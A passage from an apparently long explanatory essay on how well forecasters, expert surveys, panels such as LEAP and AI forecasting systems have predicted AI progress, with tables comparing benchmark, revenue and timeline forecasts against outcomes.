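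The questions about green technology give another reason for caution. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts were more optimistic about all these technologies, which made their forecasts less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. They may have done better on AI partly because experts tend to expect a lot from their own field, and AI happened to advance quickly.

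Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of the educated public, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters in both groups didn't beat two simple formulas. One assumed that nothing would change, and the other extended the current trend. The formulas had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but that wasn't enough to show an advantage over extending the trend.

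More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance, and experts gave it 9 percent. The answer will be clear, but it will depend on one person's opinion.

### Enthusiasts predict 2025

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran what it called a survey for 2025, which worked like a tournament, with common questions, scores and a leaderboard. The 421 participants came mostly through social media and a newsletter, and Epoch AI describes them as fairly junior and mostly enthusiasts. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

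Their median forecasts of benchmark scores were much closer than those in the earlier contests:

| Question | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (1 is the level of human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software bugs | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
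| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The Cybench forecast was the least accurate among the benchmarks. Some respondents expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores, because a model that is good at finding security flaws might attract scrutiny. The RE-Bench forecast looks almost perfect, but the result comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven problems, and another model might have scored higher. Most OSWorld tasks changed during 2025, so scores from the start and end of the year aren't strictly comparable.

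A second set of questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the dangers from its models. The median respondent gave a 60 percent chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, and a 65 percent chance that the rating for the models' ability to act autonomously would rise. Both ratings rose. OpenAI stopped rating persuasion, so the question about that rating had no answer.

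The remaining rating, for help with biological, chemical and similar weapons, rose from medium to high, which respondents had thought only 30 percent likely. Many had argued that AI was unlikely to help an expert invent a truly new threat. Epoch AI thinks they were right about that, but under OpenAI's definition a model would also be rated high if it gave enough help to someone with basic training. That happened sooner than respondents expected.

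The outdated figure that misled Cotra explains only part of the error in the revenue forecasts. Epoch AI calculates that respondents who had the right figure and expected revenue to double or triple would still have forecast at most about $19 billion, whereas revenue actually grew almost fivefold.

Respondents could also enter a range that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer. For the five benchmarks, between 70 and 87 percent of these ranges contained it, which is decent calibration. For revenue, only 58 percent did.

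The survey gives little support to either side of the wider dispute. People who expected machines to surpass workers by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. The second group's forecasts were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect AGI to take a long time and still expect rapid progress on benchmarks, as Kapoor and Narayanan do.

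### Why skill at geopolitics didn't carry over

Superforecasters mostly earned their reputations on questions such as whether a government would fall within a year. They did worse at predicting AI benchmark results, and several things could explain why.

Tournament forecasters may have learned the wrong habits. According to *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023), "Things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for short-term forecasts but may be a bad one for longer periods. The rule usually works for elections, but someone who applied it to the MATH benchmark in 2021 would have been wrong within a year. Forecasters also have less chance to unlearn a habit when a question takes several years to resolve.

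Superforecasters also missed news that specialists had heard. In the first stage of the 2022 tournament, they gave only a 5 percent chance that the best score on the MATH benchmark would exceed 55 percent in 2024. Google's Minerva model had raised the record from 7 to 50 percent at about the time they were answering. Steinhardt thinks the experts may have done better simply because they already knew about Minerva, and that some superforecasters may have run out of time.

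Good forecasters usually start from a base rate, how often similar things have happened before, and it wasn't obvious which one to use. Progress on MATH had been slow, but few people had tried to improve the scores. Other new benchmarks were a better comparison. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score had risen from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year of its release.

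This doesn't mean that specialists should do the forecasting. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, notes that experts are often poor forecasters in their own field, and that skill at forecasting one field doesn't necessarily carry over to another. The Metaculus community, which anyone can join, did at least as well as Steinhardt on his benchmarks. Its members chose to forecast those questions, so they may have followed AI more closely than a typical superforecaster without being researchers.

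### Were they wrong about AI or about benchmarks?

A skeptic could accept all these results and say that forecasters underestimated progress on tests, not progress in AI's usefulness. This objection has some merit. People who publish a new benchmark usually choose tasks that current systems fail, so scores have a lot of room to rise and almost none to fall. Developers can then work specifically on raising their scores, as some did with SWE-bench. A big surprise is therefore much more likely to be upward, whether or not AI is becoming more useful.

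Some results outside the benchmarks also support the skeptic. Open Philanthropy's forecasters overestimated computing power and the number of papers, though some of those questions were poor proxies. The AI Digest's respondents expected public concern to grow much more than it did. Even in Steinhardt's contest, AI did worse than forecast on the altered pictures, which tested the robustness of image recognition rather than its performance under normal conditions.

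But forecasters also made errors outside AI benchmarks. They underestimated AI's performance on the mathematical olympiad, which existed long before anyone used it to test AI. The AI Digest's respondents, who were more enthusiastic about AI than almost anyone, made their largest underestimate on revenue. So forecasters have underestimated several things that matter, but not everything about AI. A tournament that covers abilities, sales and effects on the public can show which part of a person's view was wrong, if the organizers report the categories separately.

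### AI systems as forecasters

AI companies and hobbyists now enter AI systems in forecasting tournaments, and by the second half of 2026 the best systems performed close to the level of the best human forecasters. The two main comparisons between AI and human forecasters use different methods and have different weaknesses.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses "dataset questions", which a program generates from sources such as stock prices and economic statistics, and "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in October 2025 superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best AI model had 0.101. The institute later extended the trend and projected that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026.

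In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on the benchmark. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model weigh their reasoning. It was the first AI system to rank above the median superforecaster on market questions.

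The superforecasters had last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024. The latest models forecast none of the same questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for how difficult it thinks each question was. "Parity" here also means that the difference in scores was too small to rule out chance, which doesn't prove that the models and superforecasters are equally accurate.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected strongly. In *Not So Fast*, the company complains that the 2024 superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely revised their forecasts, while they normally do better by discussing questions in teams. It also argues that AI models may be copying the market. When the institute showed GPT-4.5 the market prices, the model's forecasts correlated almost perfectly with them (0.994). These criticisms are fair, although the company has an obvious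 interest in the answer.

The copying problem affects people too. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared ForecastBench entrants with the market prices they had been given. As of 11 August, the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters, and of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price. None did reliably better after Dominus allowed for the number of tests. The two that came closest were one of Cassi's systems and the median superforecaster.

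Metaculus's series, FutureEval, avoids the outdated human scores because its professional forecasters, called Pros, answer new questions each season. The organizers hide the Pros' answers from the bots, then compare a team of ten Pros with a team of the ten best bots. On yes-or-no questions, they use each team's median forecast. To calculate the score, they divide the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome by the probability the Pros gave it, take the natural logarithm, and multiply by 100. If the Pros gave the outcome 60 percent, a score of −20 would mean the bots gave it about 49 percent.

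| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros |
| --- | --- |
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

For a year, the bots showed no clear sign of catching up with the Pros. Then most of the gap closed between mid-2025 and spring 2026. Metaculus reports that the Pros won 64 percent of the questions that spring, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins.

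*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the summer difference was far too small to tell the teams apart. Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot, compared with nine in spring. Pooling all 274 bots instead of the best ten lowered the score to −12.08, so adding many weak forecasters to a pool can worsen its score.

Other tournaments show the same trend. In August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, which people also enter (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). De Neufville, who works with a company that builds such systems, now considers AI close to human performance, though he did not a year earlier.

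### A forecaster with no side in the dispute

If AI forecasts about as well as the best human forecasters, a skeptic and an enthusiast might ask it about their disagreement. It has no reputation to protect and can answer thousands of questions in a day. It could estimate how likely a near-term event would be if each side were right, which would help them find, without weeks of discussion, questions whose answers would favor one side. Anyone who declines to answer a question could be given the AI forecast's score by default.

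The two sides may have less reason to believe it about the long term. The FutureEval questions in spring 2026 all resolved within a few months, and a typical one was how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on near-term questions gave almost no indication of whose view of the distant future was right, and there is no obvious reason to expect AI to be different.

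An AI forecaster may not be neutral either. If it copies market prices, it also copies the traders' opinions about AI. Google DeepMind and xAI have both entered systems in ForecastBench, and a skeptic might not want either system to predict how fast its developer's products will improve.

Even a bot's instructions can favour one side. In its standard prompt, Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly. This is sensible advice for most questions, but it biases the bots towards the skeptic's view of AI, because the skeptic and the enthusiast disagree about whether AI will make the world change quickly.

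The two sides could agree beforehand on a forecasting system and its instructions, and record its forecasts next to their own. If it did better than both of them on the questions where they disagreed, they would have a reason to take its longer-term forecasts seriously. They would still have to wait for the events to find out who was right.

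## Expert surveys and repeated panels

Tournaments and prediction markets attract people who like forecasting. Finding out what AI researchers in general expect requires asking them, usually with a questionnaire that takes minutes rather than days to complete.

In a one-time anonymous survey, each person answers once and the organizers publish figures for the whole group. In a panel, the same people answer repeatedly, and the organizers keep each person's forecasts to score later.

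A one-time survey gives respondents little reason to answer carefully. Suppose a researcher says in 2023 that machines have a 50 percent chance of outdoing people at everything by 2040. Nobody will remind the researcher of the forecast then, and a careless answer earns the same payment as a careful one. AI Impacts, a research organization that has surveyed AI researchers four times, has put anonymized answers online. Readers can score those answers, but they can't connect a score to a name or ask that person for another forecast.

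A short deadline helps because predictions can be scored soon after they are made. The AI Digest's survey about 2025 asked people only once but scored their answers a year later. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a new round in which every question is optional. This makes it easier to take part, but someone who answers only the questions they feel sure about can't be compared directly with someone who answers them all.

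### From Müller and Bostrom to AI Impacts

Surveys about human-level AI date back more than 50 years. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes several early ones, including three that asked different groups different questions. In 1972 Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take computers to show the intelligence of an adult human, and the most common answer was more than 50 years. At a conference in 2006, about four in five participants thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it. But 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI gave AI a 50 percent chance of doing Nobel-level research by 2045.

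The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran their own survey in 2012 and 2013. They asked four groups when there would be a 50 percent chance of "high-level machine intelligence":

| Group | Replies | Median date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 |
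| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2040 |

People who had gone to the AGI conferences were the most likely to reply. They supplied 42 percent of the answers, and their median was the same as the overall median. The other three groups had medians eight to ten years later. Müller and Bostrom had organized or hosted the conferences that the first two groups attended, which probably explains why those groups replied so often.

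The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as AI that could do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have specified what "most" meant. It could mean most of the professions that exist, or the ones that most working people do. One expert wrote that they couldn't say what a typical human was. If AI does office work well in 2040 but can't do plumbing, both sides may be able to claim the survey supports them.

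The AI Impacts surveys, which began in 2016, asked about a much harder milestone than Müller and Bostrom did. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues define high-level machine intelligence as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ...". The 2016 survey gave a date of 2061. Because "every task" is much harder than "most professions", this date doesn't mean that experts had become more pessimistic than Müller and Bostrom's respondents.

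For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts contacted about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading venues, and 2,778 answered. It has kept most of its questions the same from one survey to the next, which makes changes over time easier to interpret. But each survey mostly reports results for a group, so a change in the average doesn't show how many individuals changed their minds.

### Every task or every occupation?

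AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. These are the dates by which the combined forecasts reached 50 percent:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too, or will soon afterwards. The two dates should therefore be close, and a gap of 69 years looks like a framing effect, where the way a question is asked changes the answer.

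Sarma and colleagues say that the occupation question requires economic deployment as well as ability, which would justify a later date. However, the survey told respondents in both cases to "think feasibility, not adoption", an instruction that some may have ignored.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they point out two other differences between the questions. Only the task question asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the occupation question, respondents had to predict when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such an occupation may well lead people to choose a later date for all jobs.

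Forecasts also depend on whether the survey asks for years or probabilities, even when the definition stays the same. Half the respondents named the years by which the probability would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The other half gave the probability of reaching the milestone within certain periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023, the 50 percent date for AI doing every task was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's. An enthusiast could accurately quote 2040 from the survey, and a skeptic could accurately quote 2057.

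The surveys are more reliable as a measure of change. The 2022 survey also included both versions of the question, and its combined forecast put the date 37 years away. A year later, even the version that produced later dates put it less than 37 years away, so the wording can't explain why the date moved closer.

AI Impacts fits a probability curve to each researcher's three answers and averages the curves. The headline date is the year when that average reaches 50 percent, not the median researcher's answer. If half the researchers were certain of 2030 and the other half of 2100, the average would be 50 percent for the 70 years in between, and a date within that period would match nobody's opinion.

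AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving two dates instead of one. It combines answers to the task and occupation questions into a 20 percent chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. The two dates summarize the researchers' answers more fairly, but few events in the next 20 years could count against this forecast.

### A famous problem, 28 years early

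AI Impacts also asks for forecasts about specific tasks, some of which can be checked much sooner. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave all but six of 39 tasks at least a 50 percent chance of being feasible within ten years. One of the six exceptions was solving a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in 2026. According to Todd, more than 1,000 researchers took part, and their median date for the mathematics task was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI's AI solved the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that the Fields medallists protested a week after AI solved one of the field's biggest open problems. In November Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann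 hypothesis.

Researchers could still have thought 2026 was possible when the median forecast was 2054. A researcher who gave a 50 percent chance over 30 years, and thought the chance was the same every year, would have given about 2.3 percent a year, or 4.5 percent by the end of 2026. By Bayes' rule, the result favours someone who had said 30 percent over this researcher by almost seven to one.

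The forecast looks even worse if AI Impacts kept its earlier definition of "feasible". In 2023, AI Impacts counted a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. By that definition, solving a Millennium problem may have become feasible in 2025, within a year of the survey.

Alpöge guided Claude for part of the proof, so AI didn't solve the problem alone. That matters for a bet on autonomous research, like Daniel Litt's, but it can't explain much of a 28-year error unless researchers expected AI to need decades to go from helping with such a proof to finding one by itself.

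It is also hard to learn much from the mistake. The respondents are anonymous, so nobody can ask those who said 2054 what they overlooked, or check whether those who expected an earlier date were also right about other things. Because the results came out more than a year after the survey, critics couldn't challenge the forecast while it was new.

### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its panel, LEAP, to avoid several of these problems. Besides the 339 experts, the panel has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute started the surveys, which it calls waves, in June 2025 and plans to run them monthly for at least three years.

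Each wave has five or six questions, with resolution criteria and, where possible, a recent figure to start from. For a quantity such as a test score, panelists usually give three numbers, which they think the result has a 25, 50 and 75 percent chance of falling below. They also explain their reasoning in writing.

Murphy and colleagues report that experts earn $2,000 for a full year, or about $167 per survey. Prizes also reward accuracy, measured with proper scoring rules, and the best written reasoning. Panelists can compare their forecasts with other people's. The institute planned to repeat old questions starting in the second year, which would let it distinguish changes in individuals' opinions from changes in who replied.

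Experts still face less pressure than they would in a public bet. The institute publishes its main results by group, so an expert can be badly wrong without much embarrassment, though Benjamin Todd chose to publish his own errors.

### Forecasts against outcomes

LEAP's first forecasts are already old enough to check. On most of these questions, AI moved faster than the typical panelist expected:

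| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best score on FrontierMath | Median expert: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Median expert: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
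| Share of US work hours assisted by AI | Most panelists: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

AI passed the median expert's 2030 forecast for FrontierMath about four years early. The public's median forecast, 50 percent by 2030, was even further off. But 23 percent of the experts had expected a score of at least 90 percent by 2030, so a sizeable minority had roughly foreseen the score AI would reach, if not how soon.

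LiveCodeBench Pro is a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. The survey ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, and soon afterwards OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the score that the median expert had forecast for five years later.

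A reader pointed out that the hard set behind that score had only 15 problems, so the median forecast for 2026 amounted to about two. Before GPT-5.2, the four leading models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, about three more than the forecast. Todd gives a best score of 53 percent by the end of 2025, which would be eight problems. The forecast was clearly too low, but the test is too small to measure precisely how far AI had advanced.

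METR measures an AI system's time horizon by timing human experts on software tasks and finding the task length at which the system succeeds a given share of the time. An 80 percent time horizon of three hours means the system succeeds about 80 percent of the time on tasks that take an expert three hours. The AI itself may need much less time.

The best horizon was 1.5 hours when LEAP's eighth wave opened on 20 April 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert's forecast was only about 18 minutes higher than that result, with almost eight months left in the forecast period. The forecast may still be close if METR's measurements level off, but that would be a sharp change.

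In a longer-term forecast from the same survey, the median expert expected AI to reach an eight-hour horizon in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028, and the median member of the public in 2037. Superforecasters usually expect slightly slower progress than experts, but this is one of the few questions on which they expected faster progress.

Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that by July. Todd, by contrast, forecast $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of the year and now thinks this could be too high.

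Panelists forecast that AI's share of work hours would reach 4 percent. That looks too low against the later figure of 5.7 percent, but they may have overestimated the growth. Their forecast was low because they saw an outdated starting figure of 2 percent, from which they expected the share to double. The share grew by only about 40 percent from the revised starting figure of 4.1 percent, if the 5.7 percent figure used the same method.

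In LEAP's second wave, the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A news summary by Victoria Bazir puts the figure for 2030 at 20 percent. AI did so in 2026. Because substantial assistance was enough, there is little doubt that the result counts despite Alpöge's role.

These experts came much closer than the researchers who had said 2054. But their question was easier, and they answered it in 2025, after AI had improved further, so the comparison doesn't prove that a panel produces better forecasts. The pessimists on the panel made the serious argument that gifted students can solve olympiad problems in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can occupy a mathematician's whole career and remain unsolved. Todd had also thought there might be a larger gap between hard problems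 with known answers and new discoveries.

Another reason Todd gives for underestimating benchmarks is that he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 percent is the same "size" of improvement as one from 10 to 20 percent. Someone who instead forecasts by adding the same number of points each year will repeatedly guess too low in a test's early stages.

One of the panel's recent questions also had a strict criterion. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the question, which was whether the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave this a 50 percent chance of happening by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order didn't count because Anthropic had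 already released the models, so experts who had expected governments to intervene soon were broadly right but can't yet be scored as correct.

### Who agrees to answer

A survey can misrepresent experts if the people who reply differ from those who don't. AI Impacts got answers from about 15 percent of the researchers it contacted in 2023. Its *FAQ* argues that this response rate is normal for such a large survey. To avoid bias, AI Impacts paid participants, sent many reminders, and described the topic vaguely as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI wouldn't be especially keen to answer.

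Researchers who had done their first degree in Asia were less likely to reply and expected high-level machine intelligence sooner, so a perfectly representative survey might have produced somewhat earlier dates. AI Impacts itself describes its respondents' forecasts as rough estimates and sees little reason to think they are highly reliable.

LEAP asks for much more of people's time, and fewer agreed. Of the 1,640 industry professionals on the institute's expanded list, 57 completed at least one survey, or about 3.5 percent. Among policy specialists, 96 of 881 did, or about 11 percent. The first wave also had too many people with ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, and too few from the leading AI companies:

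| Share of the group | People invited | People who answered | After weighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ties to effective altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |
| Work at a leading AI lab | 18% | 8% | 16% |

The institute corrected for this by giving more weight to answers from underrepresented groups. This roughly doubled the lab employees' influence but hardly changed the main results.

Weighting can't recover the opinions of people who didn't respond for reasons the weights don't account for. Lab employees who know about unreleased models may be the least willing to answer, and giving their colleagues' answers more weight won't reveal what they know. But computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts. If all these groups underestimated the same benchmarks, the mix of experts can't have been the main cause of the underestimates.

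### Rushed answers

The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of LEAP's first three surveys. Each survey had five or six questions, so this is about eight minutes per question, including reading the criteria and writing an explanation. Superforecasters took 90 minutes. These figures exclude time spent on research in other windows, so the true totals may be higher. The whole AI Impacts survey takes about 15 minutes.

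Todd calls his forecasts for LEAP "rushed", though they were better than most. Rushing probably does more damage when a question is complicated. The institute had to drop a question about AI in school lessons because so many people misunderstood it. Some panelists may also have misread the question about "rapid" progress that later caused the reporting error.

Extra time doesn't guarantee a better forecast, of course. Superforecasters spent twice as long as experts and still made similar forecasts on most questions.

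### What a median hides

The median expert expected AI to assist in 18 percent of US work hours by 2030, but a quarter of the experts expected 9 percent or less, and another quarter expected at least 30 percent. On the Millennium question, the median probability for 2040 was 60 percent, but a quarter of the experts gave a probability above 81 percent and another quarter gave one below 30 percent. A reader who saw only the median would think the experts were mildly optimistic and miss how sharply they disagreed.

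Murphy and colleagues separate this disagreement from each person's stated uncertainty. The total variance, a measure of spread, is the average variance within each person's forecast plus the variance between people's central forecasts. For example, suppose one expert expects a score of 10 percent and another expects 30 percent, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. The variance within each forecast is 5² = 25. The central forecasts are each 10 points from their average, so the variance between them is 10² = 100. Disagreement therefore accounts for 100/125, or 80 percent, of the total. The median of the two central forecasts is 20 percent, which both experts consider unlikely because it is two standard deviations from the score each expects.

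Across LEAP's questions of this type, disagreement among experts accounted for 51 percent of the variance, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other 49 percent. So about half of the variance would remain even if every expert were certain.

Researchers can learn more from such disagreement in a panel than in a one-time survey. As questions resolve, the institute can use individual records to check whether the people at one end of the range of forecasts were consistently closer to the outcomes, and what those people expect next. The median doesn't show this, just as the averages in the AI Impacts surveys don't show which researchers were right about mathematics.

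### What did superforecasters mean by 2028?

A summary can also hide why people gave a forecast. In LEAP's fifth wave, panelists predicted when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, the institute's own benchmark. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. The institute summarized this in a blog post of 23 February 2026: "superforecasters themselves are the most bullish group on automated forecasting progress".

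Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the word "bullish". Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* compares the post with the full report, in which many panelists doubted how much the milestone would mean. Many noted that AI does well on questions with plenty of data, such as weather and sport, but struggles with geopolitical ones. Others warned that AI gets repeated chances to beat a fixed human score from 2024, an advantage that "may overstate genuine forecasting superiority". One panelist wrote that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance".

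The complaint is partly fair, despite the company's commercial interest. Some superforecasters seem to have chosen an early date because they thought the test was easy to beat, not because they expected AI to become better at forecasting than they were. Others thought the test would be hard to beat, and one expected the last part of the improvement to be "brutally hard".

The institute did partly disclose the doubts. Just before the sentence about superforecasters, its post said that "the significance of that achievement is debated". "Most bullish" is accurate in that the group gave the earliest date, but readers would naturally take it to describe what the group thought about AI.

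A second question could have separated the two explanations, such as "When will AI beat a team of superforecasters on new questions that both answer at the same time?" A panelist who thought only that ForecastBench was easy would give a much later date for this than for parity on ForecastBench. The institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably reached that parity, but without a second question, we can't tell which superforecasters had understood AI's progress and which had only spotted the test's weaknesses.

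## Whether skeptics and enthusiasts changed their minds

When a forecast fails, people ask whether the forecaster "updated". The word covers four different things, and a person can do one of them without the others:

| What changes | Evidence that would show it |
| --- | --- |
| Someone concedes a bet | They pay, or announce that they have lost |
| Someone revises a probability | Two dated forecasts of the same event under the same criterion |
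| Someone revises the theory behind a forecast | They name the assumption that failed, then make different forecasts about other things |
| An audience gains or loses trust in someone | Readers, traders or journalists give that person's next forecast more or less weight |

Concessions are the easiest evidence of a changed mind to verify, but they can mislead because people can change their minds without conceding a bet, or concede before they have lost. Bryan Caplan changed his opinion of GPT-4 within three months but kept his bet. Remmelt halved his estimate of the chance of an AI market crash and also kept his bet. Daniel Litt conceded before AI had met the terms of his bet.

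A change in someone's probability estimate is harder to observe because most public figures never give a number. If Elon Musk kept saying "probably" while his estimate fell from 80 to 55 percent, other people couldn't detect the change.

It is even harder to tell whether someone has changed their theory, because people can reach the same number for opposite reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute noticed this on its LEAP panel, where experts and superforecasters usually give similar forecasts. In their written explanations, some panelists attributed high company valuations and the rush to build data centres to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise companies' revenues sharply without the companies adding staff. If two such people both raise a forecast by five points, they may still disagree as much as before. Litt is the clearest example of someone revising a theory, because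 he said he had stopped assuming that an AI able to write one top paper could write any of them.

Trust should fall quickly when dated predictions fail. Suppose a reader thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be careful, and right on 70 percent of dated predictions, or a promoter, and right on 10 percent. By Bayes' rule, one miss lowers the chance that the forecaster is careful from 50 to 25 percent, and a second lowers it to 10 percent. A reader can also stop trusting a forecaster's dates while still trusting the predicted direction, as Benjamin Todd does when he advises reading a company leader's "six months" as "six to 18 months."

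### The same question nine months apart

LEAP has the best measurement of revised probabilities. In LEAP's first survey, in the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists how important AI would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. The scale puts credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8 (the century), agriculture at 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at 10 (the epoch). Each panelist divided 100 percent probability among the levels. A panelist's expected level is the average of the levels, weighted by those probabilities.

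The institute repeated the question in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who had taken both surveys, including 264 experts and superforecasters:

| Group | Expected level, 2025 | Expected level, 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

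A rise of 0.20 is equivalent to moving 20 percentage points of probability from one level to the next, for example from credit cards to electricity. That is a noticeable change of opinion, but not a complete one. The superforecasters started lower and moved further, so the gap between them and the experts shrank from 0.36 to 0.17. The gap between the experts and the public grew.

The level that people thought most likely also changed. The share of experts who chose "technology of the century" rose from 38 to 53 percent. Among superforecasters, the most common choice was "technology of the decade" in 2025, with 38 percent, and "technology of the century" a year later, with 43 percent.

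Many participants moved in opposite directions, which these averages don't show. About 74 percent stayed within one point of their earlier answer, 15 percent rose by more than a point and 11 percent fell by more than a point. Out of 264 people, that is about 40 large rises and 29 large falls. If each of those 69 people had been equally likely to move up or down, a split at least that uneven would occur about 23 percent of the time. The large moves are therefore poor evidence of a general shift, and the case for one depends on the averages.

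Some of the 74 percent who stayed within a point still moved. Someone who went from 7.5 to 8.4 would be included, despite moving most of the way from one level to the next.

We can't tell whether the panelists changed their forecasts enough, because nobody had asked them in 2025 how they would answer if, say, AI reached 94 percent on FrontierMath within about a year. The question is also about 2040, so it's too early to know whether a higher forecast is more accurate.

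### Months of argument

Unlike the panelists, who were reacting to nine months of news, participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were mostly reacting to each other. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), an article by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, reports that their views converged little after extensive debate. AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and superforecasters put it at 0.38 percent.

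Perhaps the debates were too shallow, or the two sides talked past each other. The institute's 2023 exchange between people concerned about AI risk and people skeptical of it was partly a test of this. The 22 participants each spent between 25 and 100 hours on it over about two months. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the concerned camp's median forecast of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent.

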